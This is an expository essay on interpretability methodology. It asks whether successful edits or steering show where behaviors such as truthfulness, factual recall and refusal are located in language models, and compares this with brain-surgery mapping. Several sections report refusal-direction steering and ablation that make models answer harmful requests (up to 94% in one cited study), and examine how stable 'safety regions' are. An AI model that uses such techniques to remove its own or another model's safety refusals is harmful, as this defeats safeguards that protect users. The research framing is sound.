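In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) edited many sites in a language model to test a result that looked like a clear case of localization.

The researchers studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They showed the model these questions with true or false answers and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. The 16 heads with the most accurate probes became the candidate location.

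The usual edit steers each chosen head with a difference-in-means vector, computed from its outputs on true and false answers. If r is the residual stream after the layer's attention step, the edited stream is

r′ = r + αWθ,

where θ contains the difference vectors for the chosen heads, W is the matrix that carries the heads' outputs into the stream, and α sets the strength. Wang and Veitch scored the model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two averages. The 16 chosen heads clearly outperformed 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

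This comparison varies two things at once, because the same activations determine both the choice of heads and the vectors. A head that barely separates true from false answers gets a noisy vector, so the edit may fail there because the vector is poor. To compare the locations fairly, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each one:

r′ = r + (a · o)Wb.

Here o is the combined output of all the heads in the layer, and training sets the vectors a and b. The product a · o scales this output at every token, and b is zero except at the chosen heads. Training raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones. To find an upper limit, the team trained all the heads together.

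| Heads edited | Usual edit | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 with the best probes | Clear improvement | About as good as training all heads |
| 16 at random | Often no noticeable effect | Often about as good as training all heads |
| 1 at random | Not reported | As good as training all heads in 5 of 24 cases |

The chosen heads lost their advantage over the random sets, even though these were the same random sets that had failed before. None of the five heads that succeeded on their own had an accurate probe. If the 24 heads are typical, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work equally well, with a 95% interval from roughly 70 to 430.

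Location still made some difference, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short, although some of those may have trained badly. The edits also involve more than a single head, because the vector a takes input from every head in the layer and Wb is added to the residual stream. Editing one head is therefore much like steering the whole stream with a restricted choice of directions, which may be why the choice of head matters so little.

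The heads with accurate probes kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, not what it writes. The experiment covers one behavior in one fairly old model, but it is a strong counterexample to the general rule that a successful edit shows where a behavior is located.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

An earlier study, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), found a similar gap for factual knowledge. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. To locate each fact, the researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer produced the answer. They then restored the original activations in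 a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

Next, they used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, by changing one MLP weight matrix. If p is the probability of the false answer before the edit and p′ the probability after it, the score is

(p′ − p) / (1 − p),

which is 1 for a complete success. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits at a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

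The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the edit score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing could add little in that test because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried using several editing methods to erase facts, strengthen them, and make the model recall them despite the noise. In these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

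Many layers may be able to store a given fact, even though only some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override information that other layers have written to the residual stream.

The result varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a wider range of layers. These figures compare whole layers, while the correlation of −0.13 compares facts within a layer. Tracing could therefore identify a layer that is good on average without showing which layer is best for a particular fact.

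Even when a fact's location is known, it can be a poor guide to where to intervene. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) avoided possible tracing errors by planting invented facts in known sets of parameters and then making the model forget them. The paper's localization score identified the right parameters almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the place where a fact was stored was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Training a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, worked better for 35 of the 36, so it must have worked better for many facts that were stored elsewhere.

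Predicting whether a localized edit will succeed is also difficult outside factual recall. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures by AI agents, found no low-compute measurement that could show before training whether such an edit would beat imitation on a given model.

### The missing premise

The usual argument for localization has one premise and a conclusion:

1. An edit at site S changes behavior B.
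2. Therefore, S encodes B.

The conclusion doesn't follow without something more. Four additions could help, and each one runs into trouble.

| Added premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness: an edit changes B only at the site that encodes it | Trained edits at random heads also make Alpaca-7B truthful |
| Necessity: B fails without S | Seeck and colleagues' patient kept her speech and comprehension |
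| Proportionality: the more S contributes to B, the better an edit works there | Tracing barely predicted edit success in GPT-J |
| Limited edit: the edit is too small to produce B unless S already encodes it | Several single heads are enough |

Uniqueness is a stricter condition than localization requires, since a model could encode truthfulness in several places. But if edits also work elsewhere, a successful edit at S gives no reason to prefer S to those other places. Wang and Veitch argue that any useful claim of localization should at least require that edits at the claimed location work better than edits at a random one.

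A different experiment, disabling the site, tests whether the behavior depends on it. Wang and Veitch did not remove the 16 heads with the best probes, so the unedited model may still depend on them to answer truthfully. Huan's team did run such a test for lying, by zeroing 12 heads in Llama. But a behavior can depend on a component that doesn't encode it. In the invented model with a signal written at layer 5, refusal also fails without the MLP at layer 20, which only reads the signal.

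Proportionality may hold for some models and methods, as the LLaDA result suggests, but researchers have to test it each time. The limited-edit premise is the hardest to dismiss. The single-head result shows that confining an edit to a small place is not enough, but researchers could still limit what the edit contains.

### Revealing a behavior or writing it in

A defender of localization can reply that training optimizes an edit to produce the desired answers by any available means, so the edit may add a behavior that the site never had. A difference-in-means vector, by contrast, only strengthens a distinction already present in the head's activations. On this view, the first comparison, in which random heads failed, was the informative one.

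Editing a network can add new behavior. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes attempts to put the rule "after A, say B" into a single spare component, at twelve depths and seven strengths. An edit counted only if it made B likely after A but not elsewhere, and raised the model's error on other text by less than 10%. Installing the rule in attention was harder than strengthening something already there, and it required changes to the query and key, the parts of an attention head that determine which earlier tokens it attends to. Successfully installing a rule in a component does not show that the component already contained it.

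The truthfulness edit is probably too small to contain the behavior by itself. For a single head, a has 4,096 numbers and b has 128, which is very little room to store the correct answers to hundreds of questions. Wang and Veitch also kept some of the questions out of training. More likely, the edit writes a new signal that makes later layers use knowledge the model already has. The head would then be an entry point, which is how Duffau describes responsive sites in the brain.

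Several experiments could help decide between the two readings:

- Estimate the difference vectors for the random heads from much more data. If noise caused their failure, the usual edit should start to work there.
- Train the same edit at the same heads to produce an arbitrary habit, such as naming a color after every city. If this is just as easy, success with truthfulness reveals little about those heads.
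- Remove the trained direction from the unedited model while it answers truthfully. If truthfulness drops, the model was already using that direction.

Whether an edit lasts may also be evidence of where a behavior is stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in known weights, then tried to make the models forget them. In a model with 1 billion parameters, a standard method called SimNPO suppressed email addresses nearly as well as a method that was given the locations of those weights. Yet SimNPO's changes were barely more concentrated in those weights than chance (0.515, where 0.5 is chance), while the informed method scored 0.915. After brief training on other people's details, the model was more likely to reveal the addresses again if SimNPO had suppressed them than if the informed method had.

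So two edits can produce similar outputs but differ in how well they last. The evidence is mixed because the two methods were equally resistant for phone and driver's license numbers. They also used different training objectives, so the location of the changes may not explain the whole difference. Refusal could be tested in the same way by removing it at two candidate sites and comparing how much retraining each model needs before it refuses again.

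Depth can also matter when every location gets a trained edit. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) trained adapters at different depths of Llama-3.1-8B. Adapters in the middle layers worked best for applying a learned procedure to new cases, and the main patterns persisted when the adapters had similar numbers of parameters. Wang and Veitch's result therefore doesn't imply that all sites are interchangeable for every behavior.

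### Controls for specificity

An effect is specific if it depends on the chosen direction and site and leaves other behavior mostly unchanged. Several of the steering studies above include random directions, which test whether the effect depends on the direction but not whether a different site would have worked as well.

Random sites can test whether a responsive site is special, but only if each one gets an edit suited to it. In Alpaca-7B, the same random heads looked useless with one edit and nearly ideal with another. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends changing one choice at a time, since a gain credited to a direction may come from the examples, the heads or the token positions. To map a behavior across depth, a researcher could keep the examples and positions fixed and compare the usual vector with a trained one at every layer.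 A peak that appears only with the usual vector may reflect differences in vector quality between layers rather than where the behavior is located.

A third control is to check whether unrelated behaviors change. When Hase and colleagues changed what GPT-J said about one place, they checked that its answers about similar places stayed the same. Surgeons can similarly test other abilities during stimulation. Aron and colleagues describe patients who couldn't name pictures during stimulation but could still match them by meaning, which rules out a general failure to see the pictures or pay attention.

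Qian and colleagues combine such checks into one score for choosing which parameters to update:

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε).

F is the predicted forgetting. R and P are the predicted damage to knowledge the model should retain and to other protected behavior, N is the change in neutral behavior, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A site scores well only if the update affects its target much more than everything else. A map of refusal could use the same idea, with harmful requests as the target and harmless requests as protected behavior.

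General damage to a model can also look like the behavior under study. On TruthfulQA, a model that answers "I have no comment" to every question never says anything false, so Wang and Veitch also scored informativeness. But multiplying average truthfulness by average informativeness doesn't fully solve the problem. If half the answers are true but uninformative and the other half are informative but false, both averages are 0.5 and their product is 0.25, even though no answer is both true and informative. Multiplying the two scores for each answer before averaging would give zero.

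Refusal is especially easy to confuse with damage, because a broken model doesn't help with harmful requests either. In this invented example, a researcher steers a model toward refusal at two layers and counts how many of 100 harmless requests the model doesn't answer.

| Measurement | Layer 6 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered requests, refusal vector | 72 | 70 |
| Unanswered requests, random vector of the same size | 61 | 4 |
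| Clear refusals, refusal vector | 15 | 66 |
| Loss of accuracy in arithmetic, in percentage points | 58 | 3 |

The other rows show that steering at layer 6 mostly breaks the model, while steering at layer 18 produces refusals. The first row alone would make the two layers look equally important. A weaker push at layer 6 might still reveal a specific effect. The controls establish that the vector at layer 18 can trigger refusal without much other damage, but not that refusal normally depends on that layer.

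## How maps vary between patients, models and datasets

Controls like these can show that a site matters in one patient or model, but the corresponding site in the next may lie elsewhere. Language tends to fall in the same broad regions of the brain across patients, but not at the same sites, so surgeons can't just look up the language areas in an atlas and operate on a sleeping patient.

### Why surgeons map every patient

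In 1989, George Ojemann's team reported naming maps from the language-dominant left hemispheres of 117 patients aged 4 to 80. Many patients had small, well-defined language areas of 1 to 2 cm², usually one in the frontal lobe and one or more in the temporal and parietal lobes. Together these areas usually covered much less cortex than the classical language regions, Broca's and Wernicke's areas. They are hard to capture in an average map because they are small and their exact positions varied considerably between patients. Some of that variation was related to the patient's sex and verbal intelligence. The team concluded that anatomy alone can't locate language reliably.

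Chang, Breshears and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotactic probability and variability of speech arrest and anomia sites*, built an atlas from 1,768 stimulated sites in 102 tumor patients. They mapped the sites onto a standard brain template and estimated the probability of an error in each small patch of cortex. Speech arrest was most likely at the back of the lower frontal lobe, and naming failure was most likely at the back of the superior temporal gyrus. Both locations roughly match the classical model.

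The percentages in this atlas show where speech arrest is more or less likely, not how often stimulation there causes it. The highest value is 2.5%, yet 69 of the 1,768 sites (3.9%) stopped speech, and the highest local rate can't be lower than the average. The team had rescaled the map to match 51%, the share of patients with a site that stopped speech. The variability map comes from resampling the data, so a patch can look variable just because surgeons rarely tested it.

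Eight of the 52 patients with speech arrest had a site far from the usual frontal region, and eight of the 34 with naming failure had a site outside the usual temporal region. The team classed these 16 patients as atypical and the other 86 as classic. But at most 86 patients (52 + 34) had any language site, so the surgeons must have found none in at least 16 of the classic patients. Among patients with a known site, about 19% or more were atypical. Some of this variation probably comes from the disease, since atypical sites were more common in patients whose tumor was in Broca's or Wernicke's area.

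An atlas can still guide the surgeon's expectations. Chang and colleagues cite another atlas, from Duffau's group, that gives an 83% probability of speech arrest in the left ventral premotor cortex and a 44% probability of naming failure in the left superior temporal gyrus. If 44% of patients need that gyrus for naming, sparing it in everyone would leave tumor behind unnecessarily in more than half of them, and removing it in everyone would put the others' naming at risk. Testing each patient lets the surgeon avoid applying one rule to everyone.

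Atlases also disagree about the regions themselves. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* pooled data from 954 patients and found significant clusters for speech arrest in the precentral gyrus but none in Broca's area. It used only sites where stimulation had an effect, so it can't account for how often surgeons stimulated a place without one.

### Mapping the same brain twice

When a patient needs a second operation, researchers can measure how much the map has changed within one person. *Long-term stability of cortical language sites following resective epilepsy surgery* (Gramer, Serafini and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from 22 patients, made 8.4 years apart on average. It estimated that the language sites had shifted by a median of 0.6 cm, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 0.9 cm. Surgeons often test sites 0.5 to 1 cm apart, so the method could hardly have measured a much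 smaller shift.

Errors in reading positions off the images may explain little of that shift. In *Standardized Localization of Intraoperative Direct Electrical Stimulation Sites in Awake Brain Surgery*, two raters located the same 90 sites and differed by 1.16 mm on average. Their agreement does not rule out errors in where the surgeon placed the probe.

Maps seem less stable in patients with brain tumors. *Role of Functional Imaging Techniques to Assess Motor and Language Cortical Plasticity* describes a study by Picart and colleagues of 42 patients who had two operations. In the 19 patients without remapping, 83.3% of language sites were stable, compared with 23.2% in the 23 with remapping. Grouping patients by remapping largely guarantees this difference, so the combined figure is more useful. If the percentages refer to sites found at the first operation, about 49 of 118 (42%) were still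 there at the second.

A map can change even when the original site has not moved. *Repeated mapping of cortical language sites by preoperative navigated transcranial magnetic stimulation* describes two patients in whom surgeons found the original site again at the second operation, plus a new one in the inferior frontal gyrus. The new site may have taken on a language role between the operations, or the first mapping may have missed it.

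### What counts as another patient

For language models, variation can arise at six levels, some of which have a rough equivalent in surgery:

| Level | What differs | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Developer, architecture and training data | Different patients |
| Size | Number and width of layers | None |
| Training run | Random starting weights and order of the data | Identical twins |
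| Fine-tuned version | Further training of the same weights | One patient at two operations |
| Prompt set | Examples used to find or test the site | The language task |
| Reasoning mode | Whether the model writes out its reasoning first | None |

Researchers can hold the model fixed and vary only the prompts, or compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. The effect of the training run is harder to study, because developers usually release a model from only one run. Without several runs of the same design, researchers can't tell how much of the difference between two model families is due to chance. None of the studies below measures this.

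### Four methods and ten datasets

The most direct test of how maps vary between prompt sets concerns "safety regions", sets of parameters that supposedly produce a model's safe behavior. If such a region exists, developers could freeze it while fine-tuning the rest of the model. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that a real region should be the same whichever harmful requests a researcher uses to find it.

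They tested four published methods. One, which they call SNIP & Wanda, scores individual weights by their estimated effect on the model's loss (SNIP) and on its output (Wanda). SafeNeuron scores rows and columns of the weight matrices by how much removing them changes the model's internal representations, and keeps those that rank highly for every harmful request. NLSR selects the largest weights in a small adapter trained for safety. SafeLayer searches for a run of consecutive layers in the middle of the network.

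For SNIP & Wanda, SafeNeuron and NLSR, the team used ten datasets of 128 to 2,000 examples each, consisting of the one from the original paper and nine samples from a public collection. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one:

IoU = |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S₁₀| / |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S₁₀|.

They then ran each method on harmless instructions to find general-purpose components, removed those components from every safety region, and measured the overlap again. The ranges below cover three or four models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cutoffs.

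| Method | Unit | IoU | IoU without general-purpose components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Adapter weights | 0.39 and 0.45, but 0.01 in Mistral | 0.08 and 0.09, but 0.001 in Mistral |
| SafeLayer | Layers | Could not reproduce | Could not reproduce |

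Li and colleagues describe most of these overlaps as low to moderate and conclude that current methods don't find a stable region. But an IoU across ten sets can be low even when every pair of sets overlaps heavily. Suppose each region contains 100 weights, of which 80 are in all ten regions and 20 are in no other. Together the regions cover 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 weights, so the IoU is 80/280, or 0.29, even though any two regions share 80% of their weights.

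The same IoU could also mean much less agreement. Let f be the share of each region that all ten have in common, and J the IoU. Each of the remaining weights belongs to between one and nine regions, so when the regions are equally large,

10J / (9 + J) ≤ f ≤ 10J / (1 + 9J).

The common share is between 30% and 80% for the lowest SNIP result (J = 0.28) and between 74% and 96% for the highest Wanda result (J = 0.72). If each region were a random 1% of the weights, the expected overlap of all ten would be practically zero. SNIP and Wanda therefore find a stable core, although its size is uncertain.

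Much of that core may not be specific to safety. In the example, if 50 of the 80 common weights are general-purpose, removing them leaves 30 common weights and 200 others, and the IoU falls to 30/230, or 0.13. The real drop was smaller than this with SNIP, about the same with Wanda, and larger with SafeNeuron and NLSR. With SafeNeuron, for example, the IoU fell from 0.62 to 0.16 in Llama 2. But a model has to understand a request before it can recognize it as harmful, so the removed components may still be necessary for refusal.

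Nine of the ten datasets also came from the same collection, which made them less varied. With SafeNeuron in Llama 3, adding the last of those nine reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, whereas adding the original dataset last reduced it by 23.7%. Regions found with ten datasets from different sources would probably overlap less. When the team used datasets on single topics, such as drugs or cybercrime, the SNIP and Wanda regions overlapped more for similar topics (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77), but the correlation was weak for SafeNeuron.

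SafeLayer works in two stages, and only the first gave consistent results. The first stage compares activations for harmful and harmless requests at each layer. The activations start to diverge in the middle layers, and the pattern was nearly the same with all ten sets of harmful requests. The second stage looks for the exact boundaries by scaling the weights in a range of layers, extending the range one layer at a time, and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

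Li and colleagues did not have the original code for counting refusals, so they counted them using keywords and a GPT-4 judge. Neither method reproduced the published count for the unmodified Llama 2 model. The judge agreed closely with a human rater, so poor grading is unlikely to be the main reason. With other sets of questions, refusals by Llama 2 peaked when the range ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29. The boundary found by intervention therefore varied with the question set, although the broad zone where harmful requests become distinguishable was stable.

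The study measured how much the regions overlap but didn't test their function. Two regions with few weights in common might protect refusals equally well, just as truthfulness edits could succeed at many different heads in Alpaca-7B. Low overlap is evidence against a unique safety region, but it doesn't show that freezing one of these regions is useless.

### Steering across model families

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies of these methods used only a few models.

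One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favoring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. On TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, it raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%. It also helped Pythia, but it lowered accuracy in three other models and made no difference in five, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama's successor, Llama 2.

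The team traced the failure to the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers. In the models they examined, correct and incorrect answers began to gain probability at the same layer, so an earlier layer offered little useful contrast.

The other two methods try to replace worked examples with a vector, for tasks such as translation and finding antonyms. Results varied widely between models even though the team searched every layer of each one, so a method's success in two or three models is weak evidence about the rest. This is consistent with the 17-model audit, in which every model responded to steering toward simple concepts, because the audit used different methods and tasks.

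Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusal across model families in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 matched sets of prompts that a model should refuse because it can't know the answer, refuse because answering would be unsafe, or answer normally. They used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus a version of each with extra refusal training.

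Some results were consistent across all six models. The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals were similar, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained on safety refusals also recognized knowledge refusals fairly well (80% to 86% accuracy), but one trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals poorly (58% to 63%). Extra training lowered the peak similarity by at most 0.05. But steering the retrained models toward refusal had a strong effect in Llama, a moderate effect in Qwen and a small effect in Gemma.

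The difference in effect may not reflect how the model families represent refusal. Son and colleagues added a unit vector multiplied by α, so the same α makes a proportionally smaller change in a model whose activation vectors are longer. They also steered at the layer where the two refusal directions were most alike, which may not be the layer where steering works best. The models may be less similar than they appear, because the team kept only prompt sets on which all six behaved as intended.

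### One direction or more than five

The kind of refusal also affects how many directions a researcher needs to control it. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), the team extracted one, two, three or five directions from a Llama and a Qwen model. They added the directions to harmless requests to induce refusal and removed them from other requests to suppress it. If P projects an activation onto the space spanned by the chosen directions, removal is

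h → (I − P)h,

which for a single direction is the ablation described earlier. The team calls a behavior t-dimensional if control improves up to t directions and then levels off.

One direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests, but even five did not reliably control refusal when an instruction told the model to decline everything. In Llama, removing the directions did little to stop these refusals, and in Qwen it often made the output incoherent. The safety directions also did little to suppress these refusals.

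The comparison between one and five is less clear than it looks, because the team extracted the two sets of directions at different points in the text. The safety directions came from the end of the request, before the model had answered. The general directions came from the end of a finished answer, long after the decision to refuse, so they may have captured how a refusal ends rather than what causes it. The failure of the safety directions to carry over is better evidence that the two kinds of refusal differ. However, Wang and colleagues removed directions only in the middle third of each model's layers, and instructed refusals may depend on other layers.

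### When the model reasons first

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning mode within one model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to write out its reasoning before answering. They steered it away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

| Reasoning before the answer | Steering | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
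| Original, held fixed | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Written anew under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written under steering, then reused | No | 48% |

The original reasoning counteracted the steering, and reasoning written under steering reversed almost half the refusals by itself. The automatic grader disagreed with human labels on 14% of 50 sampled answers, but that is far too little to explain the gap between 39% and 94%. It is unknown whether other reasoning models behave the same way.

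These results varied by layer, and the highest figure for fixed reasoning was 39%. For the same model and steering direction, a depth map made with the original reasoning held fixed would therefore peak at less than half the height of one made with new reasoning. Part of the activations' effect on refusal passes through the text the model writes, so a researcher who saw only the lower map might wrongly conclude that the activations matter little.

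### Is relative depth a fair coordinate?

To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers often use relative depth, the layer number l divided by the total number of layers L. Surgeons do something similar when they map every patient's stimulation sites onto a template brain. The template corrects for differences in brain size and shape, but the same function can still be in different places in different patients.

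Relative depth assumes that a deeper network stretches every stage of processing by the same factor. Some stages may instead need a fixed number of layers. Suppose the best layer for steering follows

l* = a + bL.

Relative depth is then l*/L = b + a/L, which is the same in every model only if a = 0. With a = 4 and b = 0.25, it drifts:

| Layers in the model | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
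| 16 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 12 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 24 | 0.30 |

The same simple rule holds in all three models, although a reader might conclude that deeper models settle on refusal earlier. To estimate a and b, researchers need models from one family with very different depths. Most safety maps come from models with 26 to 42 layers, which is too narrow a range. For example, searches by Zong and colleagues selected layers 8 to 11 in both a 28-layer and a 32-layer model, a result that fits a fixed layer number about as well as a fixed fraction of depth.

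Evidence from different model families is mixed. Son and colleagues found that their two refusal directions were most alike between 25% and 50% of the way through the network in all three families. But the layers where Raj's steering worked best came much later in Qwen than in Llama and Mistral. Relative depth is better than raw layer numbers for comparing a 28-layer model with an 80-layer one, but it doesn't put the same function at the same depth in every family.

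A landmark inside each model might work better than relative depth. The layer where activations for harmful and harmless requests begin to diverge is a good candidate, since it barely moved between datasets in the SafeLayer replication. Researchers could report how many layers after this point steering works best, for example four, and check whether that number is more consistent across models than relative depth.

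### What an average map hides

Even with a good coordinate, averaging can produce a map that fits no model. Suppose steering has an effect at only one depth in each of ten models, where it adds 80 refusals per 100 requests. That depth is 0.3 in five models and 0.7 in the other five. The average map has two peaks of 40, half the height of the peak in each model. The average peak position is 0.5, where steering has no effect in any model.

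Similarly, in *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*, the average position of the sites where stimulation disturbed word meaning falls in the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain. But the cortical sites were scattered across the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes.

Plotting each model's curve behind the average avoids this problem and shows whether a broad hump in the average comes from broad effects in every model or from narrow effects at different depths. It also shows how few models the average includes. Six maps from three families and their fine-tuned versions are closer to three independent observations than to six. If a feature appears in all three families, up to 63% of families could still lack it, by the same calculation used for three clean trials at a surgical site. That bound assumes that researchers pick families at random, but in practice they pick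 the ones with downloadable weights.

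## How a localization claim should be validated

Maps differ between individuals, so surgeons can't check a new one against a standard atlas. Instead, they look at how patients fare afterwards, whether recordings of brain activity point to the same places, and whether a second mapping method gives the same result. Each of these checks has a counterpart for transformers, and each can be misleading.

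### How surgeons check a map

Outcomes matter most to patients. The low rate of lasting deficits in San Francisco supports the policy of cutting through negative sites, although it is weak evidence about any single site. Outcomes can also support a new method. *Comparing navigated transcranial magnetic stimulation mapping and “gold standard” direct cortical stimulation* (Jeltema, Ohlerth and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis of patients whose surgeons mapped movement with magnetic stimulation before operating. These patients had fewer new permanent motor deficits and more often had the whole tumor removed. The meta-analysis still calls for randomized trials, since hospitals that use the method may differ in other ways.

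Recordings of brain activity, which supported the timing results of Belkhir and colleagues, don't use stimulation, so spreading current can't distort them. Jeltema and colleagues review a study of nine epilepsy patients in which the results of electrical stimulation agreed considerably with recordings of high-gamma activity, the fast electrical signals of working cortex. But like functional MRI, such recordings can't establish that the patient needs a region.

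The third check has produced the most data. Jeltema and colleagues collected 35 articles that compared magnetic stimulation through the skull with direct stimulation of the same patients' brains. For movement, the two methods located the same muscle 2 to 16 mm apart on average, usually less than 10 mm. For language, the results varied widely. Sensitivity, the share of positive regions under direct stimulation that magnetic stimulation also marked, ranged from 10% to 100%, and specificity, the share of negative regions that it left unmarked, ranged from 13.3% to 98%.

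Much of this range comes from the criterion for a positive region. One study in the review applied three criteria to the same 20 patients:

| A region is positive if the patient makes | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 92.7% | 13.3% | 106.0% |
| Errors in two of three trials | 68.3% | 50.8% | 119.1% |
| Errors in at least 20% of trials | 51.2% | 64.2% | 115.4% |

The last column is a quick check of whether a map is informative. Marking each region at random with probability q gives a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 100% for any q. All three maps are only modestly better than this, and a paper that reported only the 92.7% would give a very different impression.

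Most articles on language recommend the method mainly for its negative results. In this study, 79% to 84% of the negative results were correct. But the published figures imply that only about a quarter of the regions were positive under direct stimulation, so calling every region negative would have been correct about 75% of the time.

In a study of movement mapping in 12 patients, sensitivity also depended on how the team analyzed the magnetic stimulation data, ranging from 38% to 83%.

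### When the reference is wrong

All these figures treat direct stimulation as the truth, although it makes errors of its own. Take the earlier example, in which 6% of sites are essential for naming, stimulation disrupts 80% of trials there, and patients fail 10% of trials elsewhere. The two-of-three rule then marks 89.6% of essential sites and 2.8% of the others. The share of marked sites that are essential is

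(0.06 × 0.896) / (0.06 × 0.896 + 0.94 × 0.028) ≈ 67%.

A flawless new method would mark only that 67%, so it would appear to miss a third of the language sites.

The opposite error, which is harder to notice, occurs when a method makes the same mistakes as the reference and so looks more accurate than it is. Electrical and magnetic stimulation can both excite passing fibers, so some of the sites they agree on may be false positives. Two steering methods that start from the same difference-in-means vector have the same problem. A second method is most informative when its errors have different causes from those of the first.

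### Locating a site by regression

Researchers have also developed a more careful way to find a site with magnetic stimulation. The coil's electric field covers a wide area of cortex, so the spot under the coil isn't necessarily the one that moves the muscle. In *Effects of electric field direction on TMS-based motor cortex mapping*, Jing, Numssen and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1,000 pulses for each of 14 people, with the coil at a random position and angle each time, and recorded the response of a hand muscle. They used a model of each person's head to calculate the field that every pulse produced at thousands of points on the cortex. At each point they fitted an S-shaped curve of muscle response against field strength, and they took the point with the best fit as the site.

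If one small area drives the muscle, the field in that area should predict the response wherever the coil is. At the best point, the curve relating field to response explained 60% of the variation on average. After about 300 pulses, the estimated site stayed within 1 mm of the final estimate.

The team then tested the result in ten new people. They calculated the coil placement that would produce the strongest field at each person's estimated site, and compared it with four placements 10 mm away. The calculated placement produced larger muscle responses than any of the four. The test was fair because the prediction could easily have failed. But it confirms only the position within the motor cortex, not the choice of region, because the team had restricted the search to the precentral gyrus. They did this because neighboring areas receive similar fields and might have fitted well by accident.

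A transformer version would perturb the activations at many layers at once, at random strengths, and measure their component along the refusal direction at each layer. The researcher would then regress the log-odds of refusal on that component, separately for each layer. This doesn't require a model of the electric field, as brain stimulation does, because the activations can be measured directly.

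The difficulty is that a push stays in the residual stream. Suppose that only layer 20 reads the refusal signal, that the log-odds rise in proportion to what it reads, and that the researcher adds an independent random push of the same typical size before every layer. The component at layer l is then the sum of l pushes, and the fit at that layer is

R²(l) = min(l, 20) / max(l, 20).

The fit equals 1 at layer 20, but it is still 0.95 at layers 19 and 21 and 0.80 at layers 16 and 25. With real data, noise could easily move the peak by several layers. A better design sets the component to a fresh random value before every layer, which erases the earlier pushes. The fit is then 1 at layer 20 and 0 at every other layer. No magnetic coil can do this, because it can't give neighboring patches of cortex unrelated fields. If several layers read the signal, a single regression on all layers can estimate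 each one's share.

### What 320 tests produce by chance

An ordinary sweep is simpler to run, but it involves many more tests than it seems to. With 32 layers and 10 strengths, a researcher compares the refusal vector with a random one 320 times. If the refusal vector does nothing special anywhere, a 5% significance test will still find an effect in

320 × 0.05 = 16

of the comparisons, on average. Nor will the 16 be scattered evenly. Neighboring layers and strengths give similar results on the same prompts, so false positives tend to occur together and look like a peak.

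In a famous brain imaging study, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how several standard methods, including causal ones, similarly produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians could contribute corrections for multiple testing when researchers screen thousands of neurons.

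The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/320, or about 0.00016. Any effect large enough to matter will still pass. If some requests change from an answer to a refusal and none change the other way, five changes are enough for significance at 5%, and 13 are enough after the correction.

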